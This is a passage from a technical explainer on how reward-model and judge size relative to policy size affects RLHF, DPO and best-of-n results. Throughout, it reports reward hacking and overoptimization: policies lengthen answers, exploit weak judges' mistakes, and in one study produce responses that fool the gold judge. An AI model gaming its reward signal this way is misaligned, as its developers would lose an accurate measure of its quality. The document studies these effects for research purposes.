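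Anthropic also found that its preference models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. This may be partly because good responses are harder to tell apart, which would be a reason to use a more capable reward model as the policy improves. But the training data also contained few such pairs, and collecting more of them would help.

*Llama 2* (2023) argues for a large reward model on the grounds that it should have the same knowledge as the policy. Meta therefore started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model. A reward model that lacks some fact can't distinguish a correct answer from a fluent invention, so it might train the policy to hallucinate. Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and tried several sizes. Larger ones were more accurate for the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising after more than a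 million comparisons.

Meta inferred from reward model accuracy that, other things being equal, improving the reward model directly improves the policy. The Llama 2 policies are not a clean test of this, partly because Meta ran best-of-n sampling only on its 70B policy and then fine-tuned the smaller policies on the selected responses, so the smaller policies learned partly from the largest.

### Reward models larger than the policy

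By the end of 2025, some developers were training small policies against much larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA trained 8B and 14B reasoning models against a 72B reward model. NVIDIA used GRPO, which doesn't use a value model, so most of OpenAI's old objection no longer applied. A frozen 72B reward model takes 144 GB, not much more than the 128 GB that an 8B policy needs during training, whereas a 72B value model would add 1,152 GB. The reward model also had less text to process because it scored only the final answer, not the long reasoning before it.

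Nemotron 3 Nano, another NVIDIA model, is a mixture-of-experts policy with 30B parameters, 3B of them active per token (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). Its generative reward model, which started from Qwen3-235B, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, scores each one and then ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) justifies using a generative reward model by citing several studies in which such models generalized better than Bradley–Terry models, which should reduce reward hacking.

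*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind of evaluator instead of the first version's 72B reward model. The evaluator compares every pair of responses to a prompt, so eight responses would take 28 written comparisons, while a conventional reward model needs eight quick passes. Despite the evaluator's size, the recipe includes a bonus for concise answers to keep responses from getting longer.

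There is some evidence that generative reward models benefit more from extra parameters than models that output a single score. On benchmarks of human preferences, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that single-score models did better at 7B to 8B, but generative ones improved far more between 7B and 32B.

Some training runs also use large evaluators just to check answers. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trains AutoTool, a 7B vision-language policy, to learn when to zoom in on part of an image. If the policy's answer doesn't match the reference answer word for word, a 72B judge model checks whether the two mean the same thing.

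| Recipe | Year | Policy | Evaluator | Largest evaluator ÷ largest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | 6B, single score | 0.03 |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 52B | 52B, single score | 1 |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 7B to 70B | two models, up to 70B, single score | 1 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 8B, 14B | 72B, single score | 5 |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | 30B (3B active) | 235B (22B active), generative | 8 (7 by active parameters) |
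| AutoTool | 2026 | 7B | 72B, checks against a reference answer | 10 |

The last column rises steadily, but the recent policies in the table are small, and anyone can download a 72B model to judge them. A developer training its own largest model has no model five times larger to use, so I would not read the rise as a general trend in reward modeling.

### One policy, four reward models

To isolate the effect of reward model size, Wang, Lee and colleagues used the same recipe to train one policy, the 7B reasoning model AceReason-Nemotron-1.0, against each of four reward models. These had 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters, came from the Qwen2.5 series and were trained on the same mixture of 82,000 comparisons.

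The main test was ArenaHard, in which a judge model compares the policy's answers to difficult user requests with a baseline's answers. Judge models tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers, so ArenaHard also has a style-controlled score that removes the estimated effect of length and formatting. The 72B reward model produced the best style-controlled score. With the 7B reward model, the ordinary and style-controlled scores differed substantially, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from length and formatting.

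In the training curves, the policy raised its reward under the 7B reward model by writing longer responses, while under the 72B model the length stayed much more stable. Gao and colleagues also used length as their example of extremal Goodhart, and here a tenfold increase in reward model size seems to have removed most of the problem.

The policy trained with the 72B reward model also scored about 3 points higher on AIME25, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, than the one trained with the 7B model. This is roughly one more correct answer. The gain is very unlikely to come from learning mathematics, because the team had removed mathematical prompts from this stage of training. In early experiments, including them had lowered the AIME25 score by 2 points. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of RLHF for reasoning to shorter, less repetitive responses, which make better use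 of a limited number of tokens. A reward model that encourages long answers would reduce this benefit, which may explain the 3-point difference, although no experiment isolates this effect.

On programming benchmarks, the choice of reward model made a difference of less than 1 point.

### Stability

Small reward models also made training more likely to collapse. Wang, Lee and colleagues describe three remedies:

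- The KL penalty has a coefficient of 0.001. Their standard recipe has no penalty at all.
- A sequence-level loss averages over the tokens of each response first, so that every response counts equally. With a token-level loss, a response of 10,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 1,000.
- Reward shaping normalizes each score within its group, as GRPO does, and then applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Scores that lie 1 and 3 standard deviations above the average become 0.76 and 0.995, so an outlier no longer dominates the update.

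The table shows the best checkpoint that each run reached before collapsing.

| Policy | Reward model | Settings | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | KL penalty, token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7B | 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7B | 7B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
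| 8B | 72B | KL penalty, sequence-level loss, reward shaping | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 8B | 72B | no KL penalty, token-level loss | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

With the 7B reward model, the remedies extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. The team credits all three, but the 350-step run already had the KL penalty, so the comparison shows only the effect of the other two. Between the second run and the third, the ordinary ArenaHard score rose by 2.1 points, while the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 and AIME25 fell by 2.0. Reward shaping kept training stable for longer, but during part of that time the policy seems to have improved in style at the expense of other abilities.

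With the 72B reward model, the run without any of the remedies did slightly better than the run with all three. A large reward model probably makes the remedies unnecessary, but these runs also used a different policy, an 8B model that scored 70 on ArenaHard before RLHF, far above anything the 7B policy reached. Some of the stability could come from the better policy. A run with the 7B policy, the 72B reward model and no remedies would have shown whether the larger reward model was enough by itself.

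*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a 70B reward model was less sensitive to the KL coefficient than a 13B one and worked well at lower values. The published recipes also used weaker KL penalties as reward models grew, from 0.02 for InstructGPT to 0.001 for Anthropic's assistant and zero for Nemotron-Cascade. This trend only suggests that larger reward models tolerate weaker penalties, because the effect of a given coefficient depends on the scale of the reward scores and the recipes differ in many other ways.

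A stabilizing technique can sometimes make up for a smaller judge. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, for a 0.5B policy trained on grade-school mathematics, a 1.5B judge with gradient regularization matched a 4B judge without it. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 minutes with the larger one.

### Which abilities improve

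A year earlier, Ivison and colleagues tested the effect of reward model size on a wider range of abilities, using older models. They trained a 13B policy, Tülu 2, with PPO against 13B and 70B reward models. Both reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons labeled by a language model. They then repeated the comparison with an 8B policy based on Llama 3 and reward models of 8B and 70B. The table gives the change in score, in points, from replacing the smaller reward model with the 70B one.

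| Ability | 13B policy, 13B → 70B reward model | 8B policy, 8B → 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Reasoning | +1.9 | +3.8 |
| Coding | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Truthfulness | +0.8 | +3.2 |
| Safety | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Instruction following | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.9 |

Using larger reward models improved the averages much less than RLHF with the smaller ones already had. For the 13B policy, RLHF with the 13B reward model raised the average from 56.8 to 62.2, while using the 70B reward model instead raised it only to 62.8. Most of the difference between the two reward models came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, on which the policy scored 46% before RLHF, 53% with the 13B reward model and 58% with the 70B one. When the team used GSM8K's training questions as prompts, the best run with a 70B reward model reached 62%.

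Both this study and *Nemotron-Cascade* found a benefit in mathematics and almost none in coding, although they used different model families, algorithms and preference data. A reward model trained on general preferences may be poor at judging whether a program works, at any size within this range.

The reward model's training data mattered as much as its size. A 70B reward model trained on a broader mixture of comparisons produced a policy that scored 51.5% on GSM8K, lower than the policy trained with a 13B reward model that used only UltraFeedback. In best-of-16 sampling on the benchmarks that need long answers, the 70B UltraFeedback model improved the average by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the 13B model, but little of that advantage carried over to the policies trained with PPO. Ivison and colleagues recommend a large reward model for the best results and note that a 13B one does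 almost as well when compute is limited.

A large reward model also doesn't guarantee a good run. When the team added mathematics and coding prompts to the 8B policy's training, still with the 70B reward model, the policy's average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. This was one run, and the same change lowered the 13B policy's average by only 0.4 points. But Wang, Lee and colleagues also report that prompts unlike the reward model's training data often destabilized RLHF or made it collapse, and they restricted training to prompts similar to that data even with their 72B model.

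RLHF can also make a policy worse at following strict instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, one of NVIDIA's 8B policies fell from 66.3 to 45.5 after RLHF with the 72B reward model. People's preferences can conflict with such rules. For example, they may prefer an essay that exceeds the word limit. A larger reward model would not fix this by learning those preferences more accurately. In a later stage, NVIDIA rewarded the policy for passing the automatic checks, and the final model scored 83.7.

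### Where larger evaluators stop helping

In the experiments above, the gains continued up to the largest reward model tested, but in *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev and colleagues, 2026) they mostly stopped before the largest size. *RANGER* answers questions by searching a network of facts. It trains a small transformer from scratch to move through the network and collect evidence. A language model judges each path, awarding 1 if the evidence supports the target fact, 0.5 if it is relevant but incomplete and 0 otherwise. The paper tested judges of 8B, 24B and 128B parameters, all from Mistral.

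The trained system answered questions less well than a conventional, untrained search method when it was trained with the 8B judge, but better when it was trained with the 24B judge. The 128B judge improved results only slightly more. One explanation is that checking whether a few statements support a given fact is fairly easy, and a 24B model already does it well enough.

These differences are small, however. On the 150-question test, the 24B judge's system scored 0.697 and the conventional search scored 0.673, a difference of fewer than four correct answers. The ordering of the judges is plausible, but where the gains level off is uncertain. The policy is also not a language model, so its ability to exploit a judge may be quite different from a language model's.

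Other recent comparisons showed no plateau. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* trained the same 7B policy with judges of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B. Larger judges consistently gave better results, even though they only had to compare two short answers. *PromptEcho* (2026) used vision-language models of 8B and 32B to train an image generator to follow its prompts. On the main benchmark, the trained generator's wins over the original exceeded its losses by 18.3 percentage points with the 8B model and 26.8 with the 32B model. The larger model's advantage was less consistent on public benchmarks. Training with it gave better scores on three of four measures, by 5 points on one and about 1 point on the other two.

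A reward model smaller than the policy can still be useful. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns a reward model for the individual steps of a solution, normally pairs a 3B policy with a 3B reward model. With a 1.5B reward model, the policy scored lower in mathematics but still higher than the baseline method.

In *RANGER*, training reward was a poor guide to choosing among the three judges. The 8B judge gave the highest average rewards during training and the 128B judge the lowest, but the finished systems ranked in the opposite order on answering questions. Mikhaylov and colleagues suspect that the small judge often rewarded paths that did not support the fact, and that the policy may have learned to exploit those mistakes.

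## Changing the sizes of the reward model and the policy together

Most of the experiments so far enlarged the reward model and kept the policy the same size, so they don't show whether a bigger policy needs a bigger reward model. Finding out requires varying both sizes, which is expensive and rarely done. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes. Two later studies of language models went further, one with models of up to 200B parameters and the other with eight combinations of smaller sizes.

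### Larger policies gained less

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models of about 9B, 32B and 200B parameters, all from Zhipu AI's GLM family. They used a single reward model for every kind of task. For open-ended chat, they trained it on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss. For mathematics and programming, they trained it to predict whether an answer was correct. The table shows the 9B policy's results under PPO with 9B and 32B reward models. MATH contains competition problems, GPQA graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench programming tasks, and MMLU multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

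| Responses per prompt | Reward model | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| 4 | 9B | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 32B | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
| 16 | 9B | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| 16 | 32B | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |

The larger reward model raised the average score on the first four tests by 1.6 points with four responses per prompt and by 1.1 points with sixteen. Under GRPO the gains were almost the same, 1.7 and 1.2 points. Since GRPO has no value model, the gain must come from the reward scores themselves.

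With PPO, the larger 32B reward model lowered MMLU scores, and on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of general helpfulness, the 9B reward model produced a clearly better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the 32B model fitted noise in the preference data, but they did not test this. The AlignBench result conflicts with NVIDIA's experiment on ArenaHard, another benchmark of open-ended requests, where the largest of four reward models did best.

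Hou and colleagues then held the reward model at 32B and enlarged the policy. The average gain from RLHF on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell steadily, from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B one. These appear to be percentage points, because the 9B policy in the table gained 4.5 points on those three tests with four responses per prompt. They call this drop in the gain "inverse scaling", but it doesn't mean that the 200B policy ended up worse than the 9B one.

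One possible explanation is that a 32B reward model is too weak to tell a 200B policy's good answers from its bad ones. Another is that the 200B policy has less room to improve. Hou and colleagues lean toward the first explanation, that the rewards are inaccurate.

Lack of room to improve seems to explain only part of the 200B policy's smaller gain. The 9B policy started at 32% on the three tests, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. If RLHF removed the same share of the 200B policy's errors, a gain of 1.9 points would imply a starting score of about 71%, which seems high for such difficult tests. But a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to fix, so the share could fall even with a perfect reward model.

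Hou and colleagues found that the gains still shrank as the policy grew when they used a 200B reward model. If a weak reward model were the only cause of the decline, using one that large should have mostly eliminated it.

The training algorithm may also be part of the problem. When the team used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, reasoning scores rose much more than they did after PPO training with the same number of responses. The reward scores therefore contained information that PPO did not turn into better answers. (The comparison is generous to best-of-n, which generates several responses for every answer it gives.)

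In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite pattern in image generation. They trained ByteDance's image generator Seedream 3.0, and a Lite version about a fifth of its size, using reward models of 2B, 8B and 26B parameters. Human raters checked whether the images showed what the prompt described.

| Generator | 2B reward model | 8B reward model | 26B reward model |
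|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 3.0 Lite | 63.4 | 65.5 | 67.3 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 75.3 | 81.6 | 84.8 |

Replacing the smallest reward model with the largest raised the full generator's score by 9.5 points and the Lite generator's by 3.9, even though the full generator started with a much higher score. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger reward models to reach their potential.

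The two findings are compatible because Hou and colleagues measured the total gain from one reward model, while Wu and colleagues measured the extra gain from upgrading to a better one. A large policy could gain little from a given reward model and still gain more than a small policy would from switching to a better one. The methods also differ a lot. Wu and colleagues passed the reward model's gradients straight into the image generator, so a larger reward model might help by supplying better gradients as well as better scores.

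### Online DPO with a judge

The most detailed study of both reward model and policy size is by Raychev and colleagues, from October 2026. Their policies wrote short stories in response to prompts, and their reward models were generative judges that read two stories and chose the better one.

They trained the policies with online DPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses and needs no numerical reward. It starts from a result used earlier for the best-of-n formula: the policy that best trades reward against KL distance multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Solving for the reward gives

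$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

The term $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

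At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred story 148 times as probable as before and the other story 1/148 as probable, so that the logarithms become 5 and −5. With $\beta=0.02$, the value Raychev and colleagues normally used, the bracket contributes only 0.2 and the loss drops to 0.60. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy change a lot before the loss levels off.

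Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of response pairs. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) describes an online version that samples two responses from the current policy, asks a language model judge which is better, updates the policy and repeats. Raychev and colleagues used 192 prompts per step. They showed the judge each pair of stories in both orders and dropped the pair if its verdicts conflicted. There is no value model, so only the sizes of the judge and the policy can vary.

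As in OpenAI's synthetic experiments, a larger model provided the preference labels in place of people. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The team then used it to label about 21,800 story pairs and trained Qwen3 judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B on those labels.

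Each size of judge had two versions. The *answer-only* version was trained with supervised fine-tuning to output A or B immediately. The *thinking* version wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained with GRPO, with a reward for correct verdicts.

The policies, also from the Qwen3 series, had 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters. The team paired a 4B policy with all five judge sizes and a 4B judge with all four policy sizes, rather than running every combination. This made eight pairs of sizes, or sixteen runs with both kinds of judge.

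The gold judge compared stories from different runs and training steps, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Each run's main score is the average rating of its five best snapshots. The gold judge also picked those snapshots, so every run's score is somewhat inflated.

### What each size added

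The table gives the ratings for the four largest combinations. All of them come from one set of comparisons, so they are on the same scale.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With answer-only judges, a 4B policy kept improving as the judge grew to 14B, 3.5 times the policy's size. Increasing the judge from 4B to 14B raised the policy's score by 163 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 72%. With thinking judges, the policy gained more as the judge grew to 8B, but lost part of that gain with a judge larger than 8B.

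Larger policies also did better with a 4B answer-only judge. The best single snapshot was rated 1013 for the 0.6B policy, 1488 for the 4B policy and 1736 for the 8B policy. Even the 8B policy, at twice the judge's size, showed no sign of being too large for it.

With the 4B thinking judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their best ratings near the end of training, around step 460, while the 4B policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8B policy at about step 130. The 4B policy clearly overoptimized after its peak. In a separate comparison with its own rating scale, the 4B policy's rating from the thinking judge that trained it rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

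The 8B policy didn't peak until step 450 with an answer-only judge of the same size, so policy size alone doesn't cause an early peak. Raychev and colleagues mention the possibility that larger policies may exploit a weak judge sooner, but step counts are hard to compare across policy sizes because policies of different sizes can change by different amounts in each step.

The four answer-only runs in the table peaked between steps 420 and 460, at the end of the recorded period, so they may have stopped too soon to show a decline. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three policies of 4B to 8B for up to 1,200 steps against Qwen3 judges of 1.7B to 14B, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Among judges that answered without reasoning, larger ones delayed reward hacking and led to a higher peak. Still, every policy,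 including those trained with the 14B judge, ended up with a high score from its own judge and a poor one from the gold judge.

The size comparisons also depend on $\beta$. In a separate sweep with an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the best gold rating from 357 to 1122, the highest in the sweep, and 0.002 was the smallest value tested. The policies trained at the usual 0.02 may therefore still have had much to gain, and longer or less constrained runs could change how much each size appears to help.

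### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

At every size, the thinking judge agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than the answer-only judge did. But training with the answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight pairs of policy and judge sizes. The exception was the smallest policy, at 0.6B, with a 4B judge. Averaged over all eight pairs, the policies trained with the answer-only judge were 107 Elo points better, an expected win rate of 65%.

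When the team resampled the recorded comparisons, five of the eight differences were clearly above zero. Resampling accounts only for noise in the comparisons. The team did each training run only once, so the results of a second run could differ by more than resampling suggests.

A second experiment removes the difference between the two kinds of judge. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one 4B thinking judge during its own training and used each copy to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose throughout:

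| Judge training step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on human-written stories | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The copy from step 250 trained a better policy than the more accurate copy from step 300. Both have the same size, format and training method, so neither parameter count nor written reasoning can explain the difference.

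One reason that accuracy can mislead follows from the DPO loss. Write $\Delta$ for the difference in brackets when the gold judge's preferred story is $y_w$. If the proxy judge agrees, the loss is $\ell_+=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and if it gets the pair the wrong way round, the loss is $\ell_-=-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Their gradients differ by

$$\nabla\ell_- -\nabla\ell_+=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

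The harm from a wrong verdict therefore depends on how strongly that pair of stories moves the policy. Two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time can do very different amounts of damage. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories also does not show which pairs the policy will write later, or which of them the program will drop because the judge's verdicts contradict each other. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure its effect.

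The problem can't be attributed to reasoning itself, because the two kinds of judge also learned in different ways. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with reasoning judges trained only by reinforcement learning, which their policies hacked much as they hacked judges without reasoning. Reasoning judges that first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning produced policies with high gold scores, but those policies' responses fooled the gold judge too, so the scores aren't evidence of better writing. At 4B, the two kinds of reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally, at 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges resemble the ones trained only by reinforcement learning.

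The gold judge for the stories may also share preferences with the answer-only judges, because it is an answer-only Qwen3 model. To check, the team had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the 4B policies' best snapshots. It preferred the story from the answer-only run in 42 pairs, 17 of the 40 with 4B judges and 25 of the 40 with 14B judges.

Raychev and colleagues reasonably call this check inconclusive about which kind of judge is better, but it does suggest that the gold judge exaggerates the difference. The gaps between the best snapshots were 135 and 269 points, which should mean about 27 and 33 wins out of 40. Both fall outside the 95% ranges for the second judge's win rates. The stories were also not obviously good. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only snapshot began with the same line.

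### An exchange rate between policy and judge size

To summarize the sixteen runs, Raychev and colleagues fitted a straight line in the logarithms of both sizes. For answer-only judges, it amounts to

$$\text{Elo}\approx c+176\,\log_2 P+136\,\log_2 R$$

where $P$ is the size of the policy, $R$ is the size of the judge and $c$ is a constant. Doubling the policy is worth 176 points and doubling the judge 136. On these figures, a developer would have to make the judge about 2.5 times larger to get as much improvement as from doubling the policy.

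A 14B judge is 1.81 doublings larger than a 4B one, so it should add 246 points. The table starts from the measured rating of 1467 for a 4B policy with a 4B judge and applies the fitted gains.

| Change | Rating implied by the fit | Measured rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from 4B to 8B | 1643 | 1645 |
| Judge from 4B to 8B | 1603 | 1513 |
| Judge from 4B to 14B | 1713 | 1630 |

The match for the 8B policy is partly luck. That run was included in the fit, whose typical error is 51 points. The fit overstates the value of a judge larger than the policy by 83 to 90 points. Between 4B and 14B the measured gain is only about 90 points per doubling, so the steeper overall slope must come from the smaller judges. In the actual runs, even a judge 3.5 times larger didn't quite match a policy twice as large.

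For thinking judges, the fitted gain is 119 points per doubling of the policy and 116 per doubling of the judge, so doubling either should help about equally. In the measurements, however, a 4B policy with an 8B thinking judge was rated 1488, 86 points above an 8B policy with a 4B thinking judge (1402). With answer-only judges, the 8B policy with the 4B judge was rated 132 points above the 4B policy with the 8B judge.

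Adding 4 billion parameters to the policy takes about as much compute as adding 10 billion to an answer-only judge. By the earlier rule, reading or generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and an update takes 6. Going from a 4B to an 8B policy also doubles the reference model, so it adds roughly 4 billion × (2 + 2 + 6) = 40 billion operations per story token. An answer-only judge reads every story twice, once in each order, so going from a 4B to a 14B judge adds 10 billion × (2 + 2) = 40 billion.

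The two upgrades used about the same amount of training compute and gained 178 and 163 points. The larger judge needs about 20 GB of extra memory, compared with 72 GB for the larger policy. It also adds no compute after training, whereas the larger policy needs more compute every time someone uses it. A thinking judge would take considerably more compute to run.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, show how a reward model changes the division of a fixed compute budget. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on mathematics with GRPO. For a 3B policy with simple rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute to update the policy. With a 7B reward model that scored each step of a solution, the figure was about 44%, because scoring used part of the budget. With a larger policy, the same budget also covers fewer responses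 and updates. Raychev and colleagues compared runs of similar length rather than runs that used similar amounts of compute, so a developer can't use their exchange rate to decide how to divide a fixed budget.

The cross-shaped grid is a more basic limitation. No run combined an 8B policy with an 8B or 14B judge, so the formula has to assume that a larger judge helps every policy equally. The study therefore can't show whether a larger judge helps larger policies more, as it did in the image experiments.

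The slopes also come from one model family and one kind of task. Judge size may have mattered so much because judging a whole story is difficult and subjective. A larger judge can help far less on a more structured task. In *QUBRIC* (2026), where judges applied a fixed list of criteria, a 32B judge was competitive with a 235B one as a source of training rewards.

### Generators and verifiers in best-of-n

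Comparing the two sizes takes less compute with best-of-n. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions had reached the right answer. At test time, they sampled 100 new solutions to each problem and kept the one the verifier scored highest.

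A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers often rely on rather coarse cues, which a small model can learn nearly as well as a large one. With their 6B verifier, accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined, as the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

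*TinyGSM* (2023) reports the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. A 125M-parameter generator with a 1.3B verifier solved 76.1% of the problems, while a 1.3B generator with a 125M verifier solved 71.7%.

A toy model shows how both can be true. Suppose that a share $p$ of the generator's solutions is correct, and that the verifier accepts all of these but rejects only a share $s$ of the wrong ones. If the program picks at random from the accepted solutions, it is right with probability

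$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-s)}$$

With $p=10\%$ and $s=80\%$, this is 36%. Improving the verifier to $s=95\%$ raises it to 69%, but improving the generator to $p=50\%$ raises it to 83%. If the generator instead starts at $p=40\%$ and a larger one would reach only 46%, the starting value is 77%. The better generator raises it to 81%, and the better verifier raises it to 93%.

The second case resembles *TinyGSM*, where increasing the generator from 125M to 1.3B improved its own accuracy by only about 6%. Which model is worth enlarging depends on how much each one improves with size on the task, so this gives no fixed ratio between their sizes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired Qwen3-4B as the generator with GPT-4o as the verifier on 181 mathematics problems. The pair did as well as GPT-4o working alone and used 193 GPT-4o tokens per problem instead of 483.

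These results don't transfer directly to RLHF. In best-of-n, the generator stays the same, so the verifier only scores the kind of solution it was trained on. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so its outputs move away from the reward model's training data.

### When the policy is its own reward model

In ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, the reward model and the policy are always the same size, because the policy itself defines the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This makes DPO a useful test of whether the size ratio alone determines how much a model overoptimizes. If it does, models of every size should overoptimize to a similar degree.

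Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries in the dataset. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further in KL distance than the larger ones, did worse and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9B model was the most robust, and with one of the losses, IPO, it showed little or no overoptimization. With the other losses and a weak constraint, even the 6.9B model peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined.

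Small models also relied more on length. When Rafailov and colleagues fitted the implicit reward of each response as a linear function of its length, length explained a much larger share of the variation in reward for the 1B model than for the other two. NVIDIA saw the same weakness in its smallest reward model. The comparison with RLHF is imperfect, though, because in DPO no separate model scores new responses during training.

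The study also found that, for DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had almost no relation to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries. For IPO, the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had more accurate implicit rewards and also wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the more accurate ones were no better at writing summaries.

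## Why a larger or more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

A larger reward model usually ranks responses more accurately, and a more accurate one should train a better policy, but neither is guaranteed. Hou and colleagues' 9B reward model trained a policy that did better on AlignBench than the one trained with their 32B reward model. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges mostly trained worse policies than their answer-only judges, which were less accurate.

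A reward model's accuracy is usually the share of response pairs it ranks correctly in a fixed set written by other models. But training depends on how the reward model scores the policy's own responses. Those scores must differ enough for the policy to learn from them, and some ranking errors harm the policy much more than others.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It writes a poor answer 60% of the time, a fair one 39% and an excellent one 1%. Reward model A scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, so it ranks every pair correctly. Reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it ranks two of the three pairs correctly but wrongly puts the fair answer above the excellent one.

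The policy has an adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training changes an answer's logit in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score, which is 0.504 under A and 0.399 under B.

| Answer | Probability | Score from A | Push on the logit, A | Score from B | Push on the logit, B |
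|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.0025 | 0 | −0.239 |
| Fair | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.0023 | 1 | 0.234 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.0002 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

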